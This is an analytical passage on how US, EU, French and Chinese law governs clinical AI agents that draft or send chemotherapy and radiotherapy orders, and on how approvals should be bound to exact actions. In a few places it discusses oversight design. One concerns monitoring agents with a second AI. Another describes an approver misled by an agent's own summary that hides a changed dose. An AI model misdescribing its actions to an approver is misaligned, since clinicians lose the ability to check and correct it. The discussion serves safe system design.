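The FDA issued the guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing a version from September 2022, and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The statute stayed the same, but the agency changed how it applies the conditions.

For treatment planning, the most important change concerns software that gives a single answer. The FDA holds that a specific treatment output or directive fails the recommendation condition, because the clinician receives an instruction instead of options. Under the new policy, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three conditions. The policy covers, for example, software that drafts a treatment plan, including possible drugs, for a patient with cognitive impairment and leaves a clinician to review, revise and finalise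 the plan. If the software also analyses brain scans, it fails the data condition and the policy no longer covers it.

This policy gives vendors less security than the statutory exemption because the software remains a device and the FDA can change its enforcement policy. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the FDA also does not explain in the guidance how it will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one. In oncology, two competent specialists may disagree about whether only one option is appropriate.

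The FDA also moved time pressure from the recommendation condition to the independent-review condition, but this seldom helps urgent software. A tool that predicts a cardiovascular event over the longer term can qualify for the single-answer policy. The same tool does not qualify if it predicts an event within 24 hours, because the clinician lacks time to consider the basis for the prediction. The agency added that predicting an event within the next 24 hours does not necessarily disqualify a tool.

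Another clarification is that vital signs taken at separate visits generally do not form a "pattern", so an agent can use them and still meet the data condition. Genetic sequences and repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor do form patterns.

Lawyers disagree about how large these changes are. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes them as incremental in its title. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), Gonzalez and Newberger consider them more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA made them without seeking public comment.

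### Three versions of the Sacramento agent

Suppose the company in Boston offers the hospital three versions of its agent, all of which read written reports and single test results but no images. The table shows how the conditions apply to the choice of a cancer drug.

| Condition | Lists suitable drugs | Prepares one order for signature | Sends the order without a signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Met | Met | Met |
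| Information | Met | Met | Doubtful, since sending an order goes beyond displaying or analysing information |
| Recommendation | Met | Not met, because the order is a specific treatment output | Not met |
| Independent review | Met if the oncologist can see the basis and has time to check it | Met on the same terms | Not met, because no clinician reviews the order |
| Likely status | Not a device | A device, but the FDA may not enforce the requirements if only one drug is appropriate | A device |

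One of the FDA's examples closely resembles the listing version. A clinician enters the result of an FDA-authorised test for mutations in EGFR, a gene that guides the treatment of some lung cancers, and the software identifies the approved drugs for use with that test. But software that recommends drugs from a sequencing machine's file of genetic variants is a device. The agent in Sacramento should therefore receive the laboratory's finished result instead of the file, and the hospital should ask whether the FDA has authorised the test for this cancer. The laboratory's software for interpreting the sequences fails the data condition.

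The drafting version is the hardest to classify. None of the guidance's examples describes an agent that fills in one order and leaves it for signature. After a first course of chemotherapy, more than one drug may be reasonable, and if so, the single-answer policy would not apply. The company could instead have the agent prepare two or three orders, with reasons for each, and let the oncologist choose. Sets of orders for a clinician to choose from meet the recommendation condition, and so does a ranked list of treatments. The guidance does not address clinicians who always take the top entry and so, in practice, follow a single recommendation.

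Software can be regulated as a device even if a professional signs off on its output. The first device on the FDA's list is software that uses a patient's scans to create a radiotherapy plan "for review by an HCP" (health care professional). The dose-planning software in Utrecht does this, so the FDA would class it as a device if it were sold in the US, however carefully the physicist checks the plan.

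The version of the agent that sends orders gives nobody a recommendation to review, so the single-answer policy, which still requires independent review, doesn't cover it. If the agent only transmits an order that the oncologist has already signed, its legal status depends on how it prepared the order.

Under US law, the listing version can fall outside device regulation entirely, because Congress relied on the clinician to catch errors. Under Rule 11 of the EU's MDR, by contrast, the listing and sending versions may well fall into the same class.

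### What FDA review would involve

A company unsure about its product can ask the FDA for a device determination through a 513(g) request, or discuss the conditions with the agency through a Q-Submission. If the product needs review, the manufacturer can obtain 510(k) clearance by showing that it is substantially equivalent to a device already lawfully on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, while devices in the highest risk class generally need premarket approval, usually with clinical data. An agent that orders chemotherapy on its own has no obvious predecessor, so 510(k) clearance would be hard to obtain.

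The FDA is still working out how to test such an agent. On 18 August 2026, it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the paper assesses risk on two dimensions: what the software does, from giving information to acting autonomously, and what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the paper's examples of fully autonomous action as prescribing medication and initiating a set of clinical orders. The sending version would rank high on both dimensions.

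No tester can try every input a generative AI-enabled medical device might encounter, so the FDA is considering a competency assessment modelled on how doctors train and earn their credentials. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages of this assessment. The first, benchmarking, takes place outside the clinic and covers clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication. For agents, benchmarking could also test whether they plan and carry out multi-step tasks safely, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

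The second stage, clinical confirmation, could use past patient data, a prospective study, or shadow deployment, in which a device runs alongside normal care without affecting it. In Sacramento, shadow deployment would show how often the agent's orders differ from the oncologist's. It would not show whether she notices a wrong order in the agent's draft, so a test of oversight would have to include her review of the drafts.

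The agency also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a device reaches the market and relying more on monitoring afterwards. Such monitoring has the same drawback as other after-the-fact review. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that monitoring may have to cover the underlying foundation model as well as the manufacturer's own model. For the company in Boston, the foundation model could be one that another company maintains.

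The discussion paper creates no requirements and is neither draft nor final guidance. Rick Abramson, director of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, has said the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The same article reports that in 2026 the FDA gave Breakthrough designation to at least two generative AI products, both of which draft chest X-ray findings for a radiologist to review. The designation speeds up development and review but does not permit sale. In September, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

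One report, Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), describes a faster path in which the federal government lets medical AI reach patients first and be proven safe later. This appears to be a second-hand account of a pilot, so a hospital shouldn't rely on it unless the FDA confirms that the pilot covers the hospital's product.

Comments on the discussion paper were due by 19 October. By November, patients, providers and companies had submitted hundreds (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Provider groups want the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate the devices. This argument is convincing for faults inside the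 software, but not for how a hospital organises its review.

### Whether software may authorise a prescription

Even if the FDA authorises an agent as a device, the agent might still not be entitled to prescribe. Sara Gerke, Ravi Parikh and Glenn Cohen raised this problem in a 2026 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* about a pilot in Utah, where a system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. They accept that autonomous renewal may have benefits in narrowly defined situations, but ask whether the system is a device and whether federal law lets it authorise a prescription.

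Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah* quotes the view that the system "should probably be considered a device" and says the FDA reportedly has not reviewed it. The four conditions support considering it a device, since a system that renews a prescription by itself does not give a recommendation to a health care professional.

Prescribing falls under a different part of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, section 503(b). Dispensing a prescription drug without a prescription from a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug" counts as misbranding, which can bring civil or criminal penalties. A refill needs the prescriber's authorisation. Gerke says in the University of Illinois' *Paper: Autonomous AI-based drug prescribing rife with potential problems* that the plain text requires a licensed human physician. The journal article is more cautious, describing it as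 unclear whether the Utah system complies. It adds that federal law would override a state law that allowed AI to prescribe without a licensed prescriber's supervision.

The main reply is that renewing a prescription is part of practising medicine, which the states govern. *AI starts autonomously writing prescription refills in Utah* contrasts this position with the FDA's claim to authority over devices that diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The reply has some force on prescribing, because section 503(b) refers to practitioners "licensed by law" and states issue those licences. A state could therefore argue that it decides who qualifies. However, a temporary waiver of state rules is not obviously a licence, and a court would have to accept that software can be a "practitioner".

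The reply is weaker on the device question, because the FDA regulates the product and leaves medical decisions to doctors. The Act protects a practitioner's authority to use a device on a patient, but only if the device is lawfully on the market and a practitioner is using it. Gerke said that the FDA had taken no enforcement action against the Utah programme and might let the experiment continue.

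In Sacramento, the prescribing question arises for the version of the software that sends an order without the oncologist's signature. If she reviews and signs the order, she is the prescriber, whatever role the software played in preparing it.

### The bill that would let AI prescribe

The official purpose of H.R. 238, a bill in the House of Representatives, is to "clarify" that AI can qualify as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs (U.S. Congress, *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, 2025). Supporters can take "clarify" to mean that current law already leaves room for AI, while opponents can reply that the bill would be unnecessary if that were so.

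According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview*, an AI system could prescribe under the bill only if state law authorised it to do so and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised it. Several FDA routes would qualify, including emergency use authorisation, which requires less evidence than premarket approval. Neither condition requires a clinician to review individual prescriptions, so any such duty would have to come from the state or from the terms of the FDA's decision.

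David Schweikert, a Republican from Arizona, introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, and the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce the same day. LegisLetter's *H.R. 238* listed no cosponsors as of April 2026, and the bill was still in committee in July. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### A federal programme for heart failure agents

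Congress has left the law unchanged, but the federal government is paying for the development of agents that would prescribe. In January 2026, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) launched ADVOCATE, a programme for patients who have heart failure or have had a heart attack. ARPA-H wants agents that connect to patient records, write and modify prescriptions, and recommend when a human should step in. Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* compares the agents' work to what a cardiologist could do over the phone.

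The programme has a budget of $62.7 million over four years. In announcing the awards, ARPA-H named three developers of patient-facing agents: Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc. They must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months of receiving their contracts. Duke University will test the agents across five health systems and rural sites. Kaiser Permanente plans shadow deployments and randomised trials before the programme produces instructions that other hospitals can reuse.

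ARPA-H requires agents to pass a case to the care team when they need help, and a second AI system monitors them after deployment. ARPA-H does not require a clinician to approve each change of medication. Stanford University is building the monitoring system, which picks out unusual cases, screens them against rules, and then uses an auditing agent to investigate and give reasons for each claim it checks. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will independently evaluate technical performance and clinical outcomes.

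Passing cases to the care team works only if the agent detects that it needs help. The supervisory system exists partly to catch what the agent misses, but if both depend on similar language models, they may make the same mistake. Updoc's design is less exposed to this problem because rules written by clinicians check every proposed action against approved protocols before it takes effect. People therefore decide in advance which kinds of action the agent may take.

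Clinicians can soon measure the effect of a change in heart failure drugs, as they can with glucose control, so a successful trial would provide little evidence about an agent that chooses chemotherapy. FDA authorisation would allow an ADVOCATE agent to be sold as a device, but it would not by itself make the agent a "practitioner licensed by law". Unless Congress changes section 503(b) or the FDA reads it broadly, a licensed person may still have to authorise the agent's prescriptions.

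## Deciding who may approve a treatment action

The FDA decides whether a company may sell an agent, but each American state decides who may practise medicine there. An oncologist's signature on a drug order in Sacramento has legal effect because California allows her to prescribe. France has a similar rule nationally. A hospital setting up approvals must therefore work out which steps only a licensed person may approve, and which jurisdiction's licence counts when the approver works in another state or country.

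### What only a licensed person may do

In California, only a natural person with a licence from one of the state's two medical boards may practise medicine. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), AI may not diagnose or treat a patient, although a physician may use it as a tool. Before prescribing a drug, the physician must carry out an appropriate examination and establish a medical indication for it. The physician need not see the patient in person or in real time, as long as remote care meets the standard of care, which is the skill and care that reasonably careful physicians would use in the same circumstances.

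The oncologist in Sacramento may therefore work from the agent's draft, but she needs her own grounds for the prescription. If the draft left out a recent kidney function result, she could hardly argue that reading the draft was an appropriate examination.

The French Public Health Code reserves diagnosis and treatment to qualified people, and doctors normally have to register with the national medical council. Radiotherapy is also subject to the EU's radiation protection directive, 2013/59/Euratom, which places every medical exposure under the clinical responsibility of a practitioner and requires the dose to the tumour to be planned for each patient.

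A licence alone does not make someone a suitable approver. A California medical licence covers all of medicine, so a dermatologist could in principle sign a chemotherapy order. Hospitals limit what each doctor may do by granting privileges, which are permissions to give particular kinds of treatment on their premises. The record system in Sacramento should check both the approver's licence and privileges before accepting a signature on the agent's order.

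### Standing orders and supervised practice

Hospitals already let staff act without asking a doctor about each patient. A standing order is a written instruction to take a specified step for any patient who meets set criteria. Doctors approve it in advance, so a nurse can, for example, give a flu vaccine to a patient no doctor has seen that day.

Federal rules for American hospitals in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, require the medical staff and the heads of nursing and pharmacy to approve standing orders, base them on recognised guidelines and review them regularly. A practitioner responsible for the patient must also sign each use promptly in the record. A standing order thus combines advance approval of a type of action with later review of each use.

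How much a protocol can authorise depends on how much judgement it leaves to whoever carries it out. "Order a blood count and a kidney function test three days before each cycle" leaves almost none, whereas "Change the drug if the tumour has grown" requires someone to interpret the scan and choose between several drugs. A protocol cannot authorise some acts at all. The Medicare rules, for example, never allow a standing order for physically restraining a patient.

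The chemotherapy safety standards of two American oncology societies, one for doctors and one for nurses, allow spoken orders only for holding or stopping the drug. A hospital could similarly adopt a protocol that lets its agent hold a dose when the platelet count falls below a limit, but lets only the oncologist start or resume treatment. Since a delay can also harm the patient, the agent would have to alert the oncologist at once.

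Standing orders work partly because a trained person carries them out. In California, nurses may perform some medical functions under "standardized procedures" that they develop with doctors and administrators. The nurse acts under her own licence, and she may notice that a patient looks feverish and call a doctor even if the protocol doesn't mention fever. An agent has no licence and knows only what is in the record. It couldn't take on tasks under France's cooperation protocols either, because French law lets health professionals use them to transfer tasks only to one another.

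A hospital that wants an agent to follow an existing nurse protocol therefore has to write down the exceptions that nurses make unprompted and specify how recent each test result must be. A simpler option is an order for one named patient that covers several future steps. The oncologist can sign once for a blood count before each of the patient's next four cycles, and the agent then only has to book the tests.

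Another approach is to treat agents like trainee doctors, whose supervisors check all their orders at first and fewer as they show competence. The FDA's discussion paper draws on this idea for generative AI. But supervisors can check fewer orders because a trainee who has handled a type of case well several times will probably do so again. The agents in PhysicianBench often failed to repeat a success, so a few good results are weaker evidence of competence in an agent than in a trainee.

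### How Illinois and Texas word the duty to review

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, is unusually direct about treatment plans written by AI. Licensed professionals may not let AI generate these plans "without review and approval". They also may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

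The act requires review as well as approval, so a therapist who signs a plan without reading it breaks the rule. It also refers to "the" licensed professional, which suggests the therapist using the AI rather than an outside reviewer hired by the vendor. However, the act covers only therapy and psychotherapy, and its definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so it would not apply to a chemotherapy order in a Chicago hospital.

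The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, lets health care practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or a course of treatment from a patient's record. They must act within their licence, tell their patients about the AI and review all records created with it, in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and up to $25,000 for a knowing one.

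The duty covers all such records, so a practitioner cannot review only a sample. But the act requires only that the records be reviewed, and it sets no deadline. A doctor who reads the day's AI-written orders each evening might comply, even if some patients have already received the drugs. Illinois requires approval of the plan, and approval makes little sense after treatment has started.

Texas legislators also made the purpose of the review less explicit. According to the Texas Legislature's records, an earlier version of the bill required practitioners to check that the data were accurate and properly managed, but a House amendment replaced this requirement with the reference to the board's standards. Those standards therefore determine what a reviewer in Texas has to look for, and the board can change them without a new statute.

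### What AB 1979 lost in drafting

California's AB 1979 will apply to the hospital in Sacramento from 1 January 2027. CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever AI decision support informs a patient's care. They may not let AI independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a professional licence, or use it to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. The section exempts documentation and communication that involve no professional judgement, and its definition of decision support excludes appointment booking.

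The bill began as a much stricter measure. The table follows the main duty through the drafts.

| Version in 2026 | What the hospital would have had to do |
|---|---|
| March | Not use AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgement |
| 9 April | Not use AI to replace that judgement |
| 23 April | Ensure that no clinical decision rests solely on the software's output, and that a professional exercises independent judgement when reviewing and approving it |
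| June | Ensure that no decision rests solely on the output, and that the professional retains the ability to exercise judgement when reviewing and approving it |
| July and enacted text | Take reasonable steps to ensure that the professional retains this ability in caring for the patient |

The most important change for approvals came in June, when legislators replaced "exercises" with "retains the ability to exercise". The April draft, which the Medical Board of California analysed in May, required the hospital to ensure that the judgement took place, while the enacted wording only requires the hospital to make it possible. In July, legislators also dropped the ban on decisions based solely on the software's output, along with the reference to reviewing and approving.

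The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) sets out the arguments behind these changes. Opponents said the bill was too rigid for tools hospitals had used for years and did not distinguish AI that informs decisions from AI that replaces them. They included Epic, the California Hospital Association and the health system Kaiser Permanente, though the last two objected only to the bill as it stood. The board's staff had found earlier versions too broad because they banned AI from replacing "professional judgement" without defining the term.

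The bill's author, Assembly Member Mia Bonta, cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when a systematically biased model advised them. Those clinicians could presumably disagree with the model, so her evidence supports the April wording better than the text that became law.

Enforcement against hospitals also became less clear. The July draft specified penalties for health facilities and clinics as well as physicians. The enacted section places the duty on the hospital but spells out discipline only for physicians, by referring to the medical boards' jurisdiction over them. It also refers to injunctions against unlicensed practice and preserves any remedies available under other laws.

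Short summaries can make the law look stronger than it is. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) describes it as requiring facilities "to ensure clinicians retain independent judgment", omitting the law's words "reasonable steps" and "the ability".

### Signing forty orders at once

Suppose the agent in Sacramento prepares forty chemotherapy orders overnight, and the oncologist has ten minutes before clinic to review them on a screen with one button that signs them all. The April draft would have required the hospital to ensure that she exercised judgement on each order, so signing forty unread orders would have been strong evidence of a breach. Under the enacted text, the hospital can reply that she was free to open any order. A regulator could answer that nobody can judge forty orders in ten minutes, so the hospital did not take reasonable steps to preserve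 her ability to judge them.

AB 1979 bans AI from independently performing licensed functions but does not define "independently", so the ban does not settle the matter either. If a licensed clinician signs the agent's drug orders without reading them, she has formally prescribed the drugs, but the agent in effect made the choice.

Older law gives the oncologist more reason to be careful, because California's examination rule and the standard of care apply to every prescription she signs, even when she signs many at once. The hospital should therefore limit batch signing to routine steps, such as blood tests under a protocol, and require a separate decision for each treatment action. The hospital could also record whether she opened each order before signing, which would be some evidence that the hospital took reasonable steps.

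### China's rule on automatic prescriptions

In 2022, China's National Health Commission issued trial rules for online medical care that require the doctor who sees the patient to write the prescription personally. Providers may not use AI to generate prescriptions automatically, and AI software may not stand in for the doctor during the consultation.

The wording doesn't settle whether AI may draft a prescription that a doctor then checks and signs. A strict reading would prohibit this because the software still generated the prescription, while a looser reading would prohibit only prescriptions that no doctor has considered. An agent that prepares one order for signature is therefore risky in Chinese online care, although the FDA may tolerate it in some cases. An agent that only lists suitable drugs is safer, provided the doctor enters the drug and dose herself.

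These rules apply to online care, so they do not directly cover a hospital ward in Shanghai. They would matter if the company in Boston sold its agent to a Chinese telemedicine service.

### An insurer's approval is a decision to pay

American insurers often require "prior authorisation", which means they decide in advance whether to pay for a treatment. This differs from approving the treatment action itself. An insurer that agrees to pay for a cancer drug has not examined the patient or ordered the drug, so the orchestrating agent must not treat the insurer's agreement as permission to send the order.

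A licensed person has to approve a treatment, but for insurance coverage, the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* requires a licensed person for refusals instead. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may deny or modify a request on grounds of medical necessity. The law does not restrict approvals in this way, presumably because a wrongful refusal can deprive the patient of care, while a wrongful approval mainly costs the insurer money.

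Texas restricts insurers' use of AI more tightly. The Texas Medical Association's *2025 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2025) reports that a separate law, SB 815, prevents insurers from using AI "wholly or partly" to make an adverse determination. KFF counts eight states that passed laws in 2026 limiting insurers' ability to rely solely on AI when they deny or reduce coverage.

At the hospital in Sacramento, the oncologist can still order the drug if the insurer refuses to pay, although the patient may be unable to afford it. If the insurer suggests a cheaper drug, the agent should return the case to the oncologist instead of rewriting the order, because changing the drug is a new treatment action.

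### Whether to license the AI itself

All these rules assume that a human holds the licence. The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model bill that would let states license companies to provide care through AI. The institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, argues that shortages and long waits already harm patients. It expects people to use AI for medical care whatever legislators do, and considers a licensed and insured service safer than an unregulated app. In a separate summary, it adds that AI could take over routine diagnosis and screening and free doctors for complex cases.

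Version 2.0 of the bill, from August 2026, would give a company a two-year provisional licence, and the state would have to decide on a complete application within 90 days. The type of licence would depend partly on how much the AI does alone. "Supervised autonomous" AI could carry out a treatment plan while a licensed human "retains intervening ability". Fully autonomous AI could prescribe without human supervision of each case. The phrase for supervised AI resembles AB 1979's "retains the ability", but the bill applies it to software that can act before anyone approves, so such wording does not guarantee prior human approval.

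The licence also depends on the patient's condition, and this part of the scheme fits cancer drugs poorly. A stable patient with lung cancer could count as having a chronic condition, because the bill reserves the "critical" category for patients at high risk without prompt treatment. Software that recommended chemotherapy for this patient would then need no licence, even though the wrong drug could kill the patient. It would need one if it also sent the order, whether the condition counted as chronic or critical.

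Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), an essay by the physician Azra Bihorac, describes version 2.1, published in September. If the state missed the 90-day deadline, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. Two-thirds of an advisory board appointed by the governor would have to support any rule that materially restricts what AI providers may do. The institute presents this threshold as protection against doctors guarding their income, but the threshold would also make it harder to respond to evidence of harm.

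Bihorac's main objection is about accountability. A medical board can examine a doctor, discipline her and ask her to explain a decision, but under the model bill the state could only act against the company whose software made the decision. States already license hospitals as organisations, but the bill would be new in not requiring a licensed person to decide on the individual patient's treatment. Nurses and physicians quoted in *Healthcare workers warn*, published by AFT, a union that represents health workers, also fear that such systems would take over clinicians' responsibilities and weaken patient protection.

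Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions of the model bill in 2026, but neither passed. The Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* (2026) would have created a "board of autonomous medical practice". Federal device and prescribing law would still apply if a state enacted a version, although the model bill describes clinical AI as a professional service and not a federally regulated device.

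Other states have considered the opposite approach. New York's S7263 would make chatbot operators liable when a chatbot gives advice or takes action that would be a crime coming from an unlicensed person. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* notes that operators could not disclaim this liability. *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026) says the bill covers whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not a developer that only licenses out the technology. The bill's sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, argues in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026) that chatbots should meet the standard that already applies to people who pose as doctors.

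In an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, the emergency physician Hashem Zikry replies that a ban would leave many patients with no care at all. He works for a company that provides care with AI, so he has an interest in the outcome, but he also calls for independent evidence that such systems are safe before they reach patients. His objection is strongest for simple requests, such as renewing a birth control prescription, and has little bearing on chemotherapy, which patients receive in hospital anyway.

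The New York bill would probably not cover the agent in the case. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) defines a chatbot as software that simulates human-like conversation, and an agent that drafts orders for an oncologist might not do this. The bill has been in the Senate Rules Committee since 5 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), and will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the 2025–2026 session ends. By January 2026, the Delaware House had passed a bill to bar AI agents from holding licences as doctors, nurses or physician assistants, the American College of Surgeons (2026) reported.

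States can act against some systems under existing law. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania's medical board took action over an AI chatbot in May 2026, the first case of its kind.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, takes a position between these proposals. In June 2026 it adopted policies to keep clinical AI under physician oversight. Its chief executive said in TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* that AI "cannot replace physician judgment". But the AMA expects AI to take on more clinical functions. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, the AMA's October 2026 framework holds that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence". Hospitals should identify the function the AI performs, examine the evidence and the consequences of failure, define what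 the AI may do, and decide who is accountable.

The framework uses the word "licensure", but according to Nonalgorithmic, a footnote limits the term to permission for a system to work "in a defined clinical capacity", rather than a licence to practise medicine. An agent might therefore be allowed to order blood tests but not to choose a cancer drug. Limited permission fits the available evidence better than a general licence, because an agent that is reliable at one task may fail at another. Abu Dhabi's health regulator is taking a similar approach. Global Times' *The Department of Health* (2026) reports that the regulator's October framework would assess AI systems against specific clinical activities and require physician oversight at every level.

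The AMA framework is not binding, and the Abu Dhabi regulator has yet to define which activities it could authorise. In October, the Federation of State Medical Boards began work on recommendations for American boards. Hospitals should assume that a licensed person has to approve each treatment action, except in narrow experiments such as Utah's waivers for prescription renewals.

### Whose licence a remote approver needs

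The company in Boston could offer its customers a review service in which its own doctors sign the agent's orders. To sign orders for the Sacramento patient, a doctor would need a California licence, not just a Massachusetts one, because American states generally treat medicine as taking place where the patient is. AB 1979 similarly defines a health care provider as a person with a licence or certificate under California's professional code. The Illinois act requires an Illinois licence, and the Texas act requires authority to provide care in Texas.

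The doctor may sign from outside California, because the state allows virtual and asynchronous care. California also makes an exception for outside practitioners who consult with a licensed colleague in the state, but they may not give orders or have ultimate authority over the patient's care. A specialist in Utrecht could therefore advise the oncologist in Sacramento on the dose plan but could not approve it for her.

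Within the EU, which country's rules apply depends on whether the care is provided entirely at a distance. Under Directive 2011/24/EU, on patients' rights in cross-border care, telemedicine counts as taking place in the country where the provider is established. A Dutch doctor who advises a French patient entirely by video can therefore work under Dutch rules. In September 2025, the Court of Justice limited this principle to care provided exclusively at a distance, in a case about dental treatment that combined remote services with visits to a dentist.

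Chemotherapy and radiotherapy are given in person in Lyon, so the hospital should not rely on the telemedicine rule to decide who may approve them. A Dutch oncologist who wanted to approve the drug order could register in France or, for occasional work, use the EU procedure for temporary services, which can require a prior declaration. A doctor in Boston cannot use that procedure and would need authorisation to practise in France. The physicist in Utrecht can check the dose calculation under Dutch rules, because the radiation oncologist in Lyon takes clinical responsibility for the treatment.

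A remote approver with the correct licence also needs the information that local staff have. The hospital should give the company's doctors access to the same record that its own oncologist uses and a way to reach the nurse who is with the patient.

### Approvers in Lyon and Sacramento

The table lists an approver for each action in the case. It also includes routine blood tests, which are better suited to advance approval than the treatment actions are. "French registration" means registration as a doctor in France or another right to practise there. Anyone who approves a treatment action also needs privileges or an equivalent appointment at the hospital.

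| Action | Approver | Licence in Lyon | Licence in Sacramento | Advance approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the record | Records administrator, by setting permissions | No medical licence | No medical licence | Yes |
| Draft the plan | Nobody for the draft; the oncologist when she adopts it | French registration | California medical licence | Yes for drafting, no for adopting the plan |
| Order blood tests before each cycle | Oncologist | French registration | California medical licence | Yes, if she signs once for all of this patient's cycles |
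| Compute the dose and approve the plan | Radiation oncologist, after the physicist in Utrecht has checked the calculation | French registration for the radiation oncologist | California medical licence for the radiation oncologist | Yes for computing, no for approving, because each plan is individual |
| Send the drug order | Oncologist | French registration | California medical licence | No for starting or changing a drug; a protocol could let the agent hold a dose and alert her |

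## Passing limited authority between organisations

The oncologist in Lyon signs drug orders and the radiation oncologist signs dose plans, but systems in Boston and Utrecht do much of the work before and after the doctors sign. Those systems must be able to check exactly what each doctor approved and whether the approval is still valid. The word "approved" beside a patient's name is too vague, because an agent could apply it to a different dose or a later version of the plan.

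Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish between a grant, which delegates part of a user's authority to an agent for a task, and an approval, which is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive operation. The hospital in Lyon makes a grant when it assigns the patient's case to the orchestrating agent, which can then work unattended within set limits. The oncologist gives an approval when she signs the drug order.

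### Tying an approval to one action

An approval for a treatment action should specify the patient, the exact action, the recipient and the period in which it is valid. For the drug order in Lyon, the approval would list the patient's record number; the drug, dose and cycle; the hospital pharmacy; and perhaps the 24 hours before the infusion. Without a time limit, the agent could send the order three weeks later, when the patient's blood counts have fallen.

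Software can enforce these limits with a digest, a short code computed from a document's content. Changing a single digit of the dose produces a different code. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built a gateway that uses digests. It turns the agent's proposed action into a standard description and shows the approver a card generated from it. The approver's phone signs the digest, and the gateway carries out only the action in its stored description. In some other designs, the approver reads the agent's own account of the action, so an oncologist could approve "continue treatment as planned" when the order contains a higher dose.

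Pollishetty and Cargill also audited ten systems that run agents. They could measure how firmly an approval was tied to an action in eight of them, and in four of those eight the action could still change after approval. The systems were general-purpose, so these figures do not show how common the problem is in clinical products, but a hospital can ask its vendor to demonstrate the same test.

An unchanged action can also become wrong if the patient's condition changes. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system that ties an approval to the circumstances in which someone gave it. If a manager approves an invoice payment and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval no longer authorises the payment. In Lyon, a poor kidney function result that arrives after the oncologist signs should likewise invalidate her approval. New results arrive constantly, so she has to specify which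 ones matter for this drug.

In the same system, each approval works only once, even if the software crashes halfway through. An agent that receives no confirmation of a chemotherapy order therefore can't send a second one under the same approval. Staff would have to find out whether the first order reached the pharmacy before the oncologist signs again.

### Narrowing authority at each handover

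In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose a framework for handing tasks from one person or agent to another. They report no implementation or experiments.

The framework sets permissions partly by a task's criticality (how severe the consequences of failure would be) and its reversibility (how far its effects can be undone). An agent may hold standing permissions for routine, easily reversible tasks. In high-stakes fields such as healthcare, it should receive access only when a task requires it and only until the task ends, with a person's approval where appropriate. The agent in Lyon could therefore have standing permission to book scans, while its permission to send a drug order would begin when the oncologist signs and end once the order is sent.

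Reversibility also determines what should happen when a task fails. An agent may reassign a reversible task automatically, but if an irreversible and critical task fails, the work must stop or go to a person. Dose planning is only partly reversible. If Utrecht does not deliver, another centre can compute the dose without harm to the patient, but the hospital cannot take back a scan once the agent has sent it to that centre. The agent should therefore ask before choosing a new centre.

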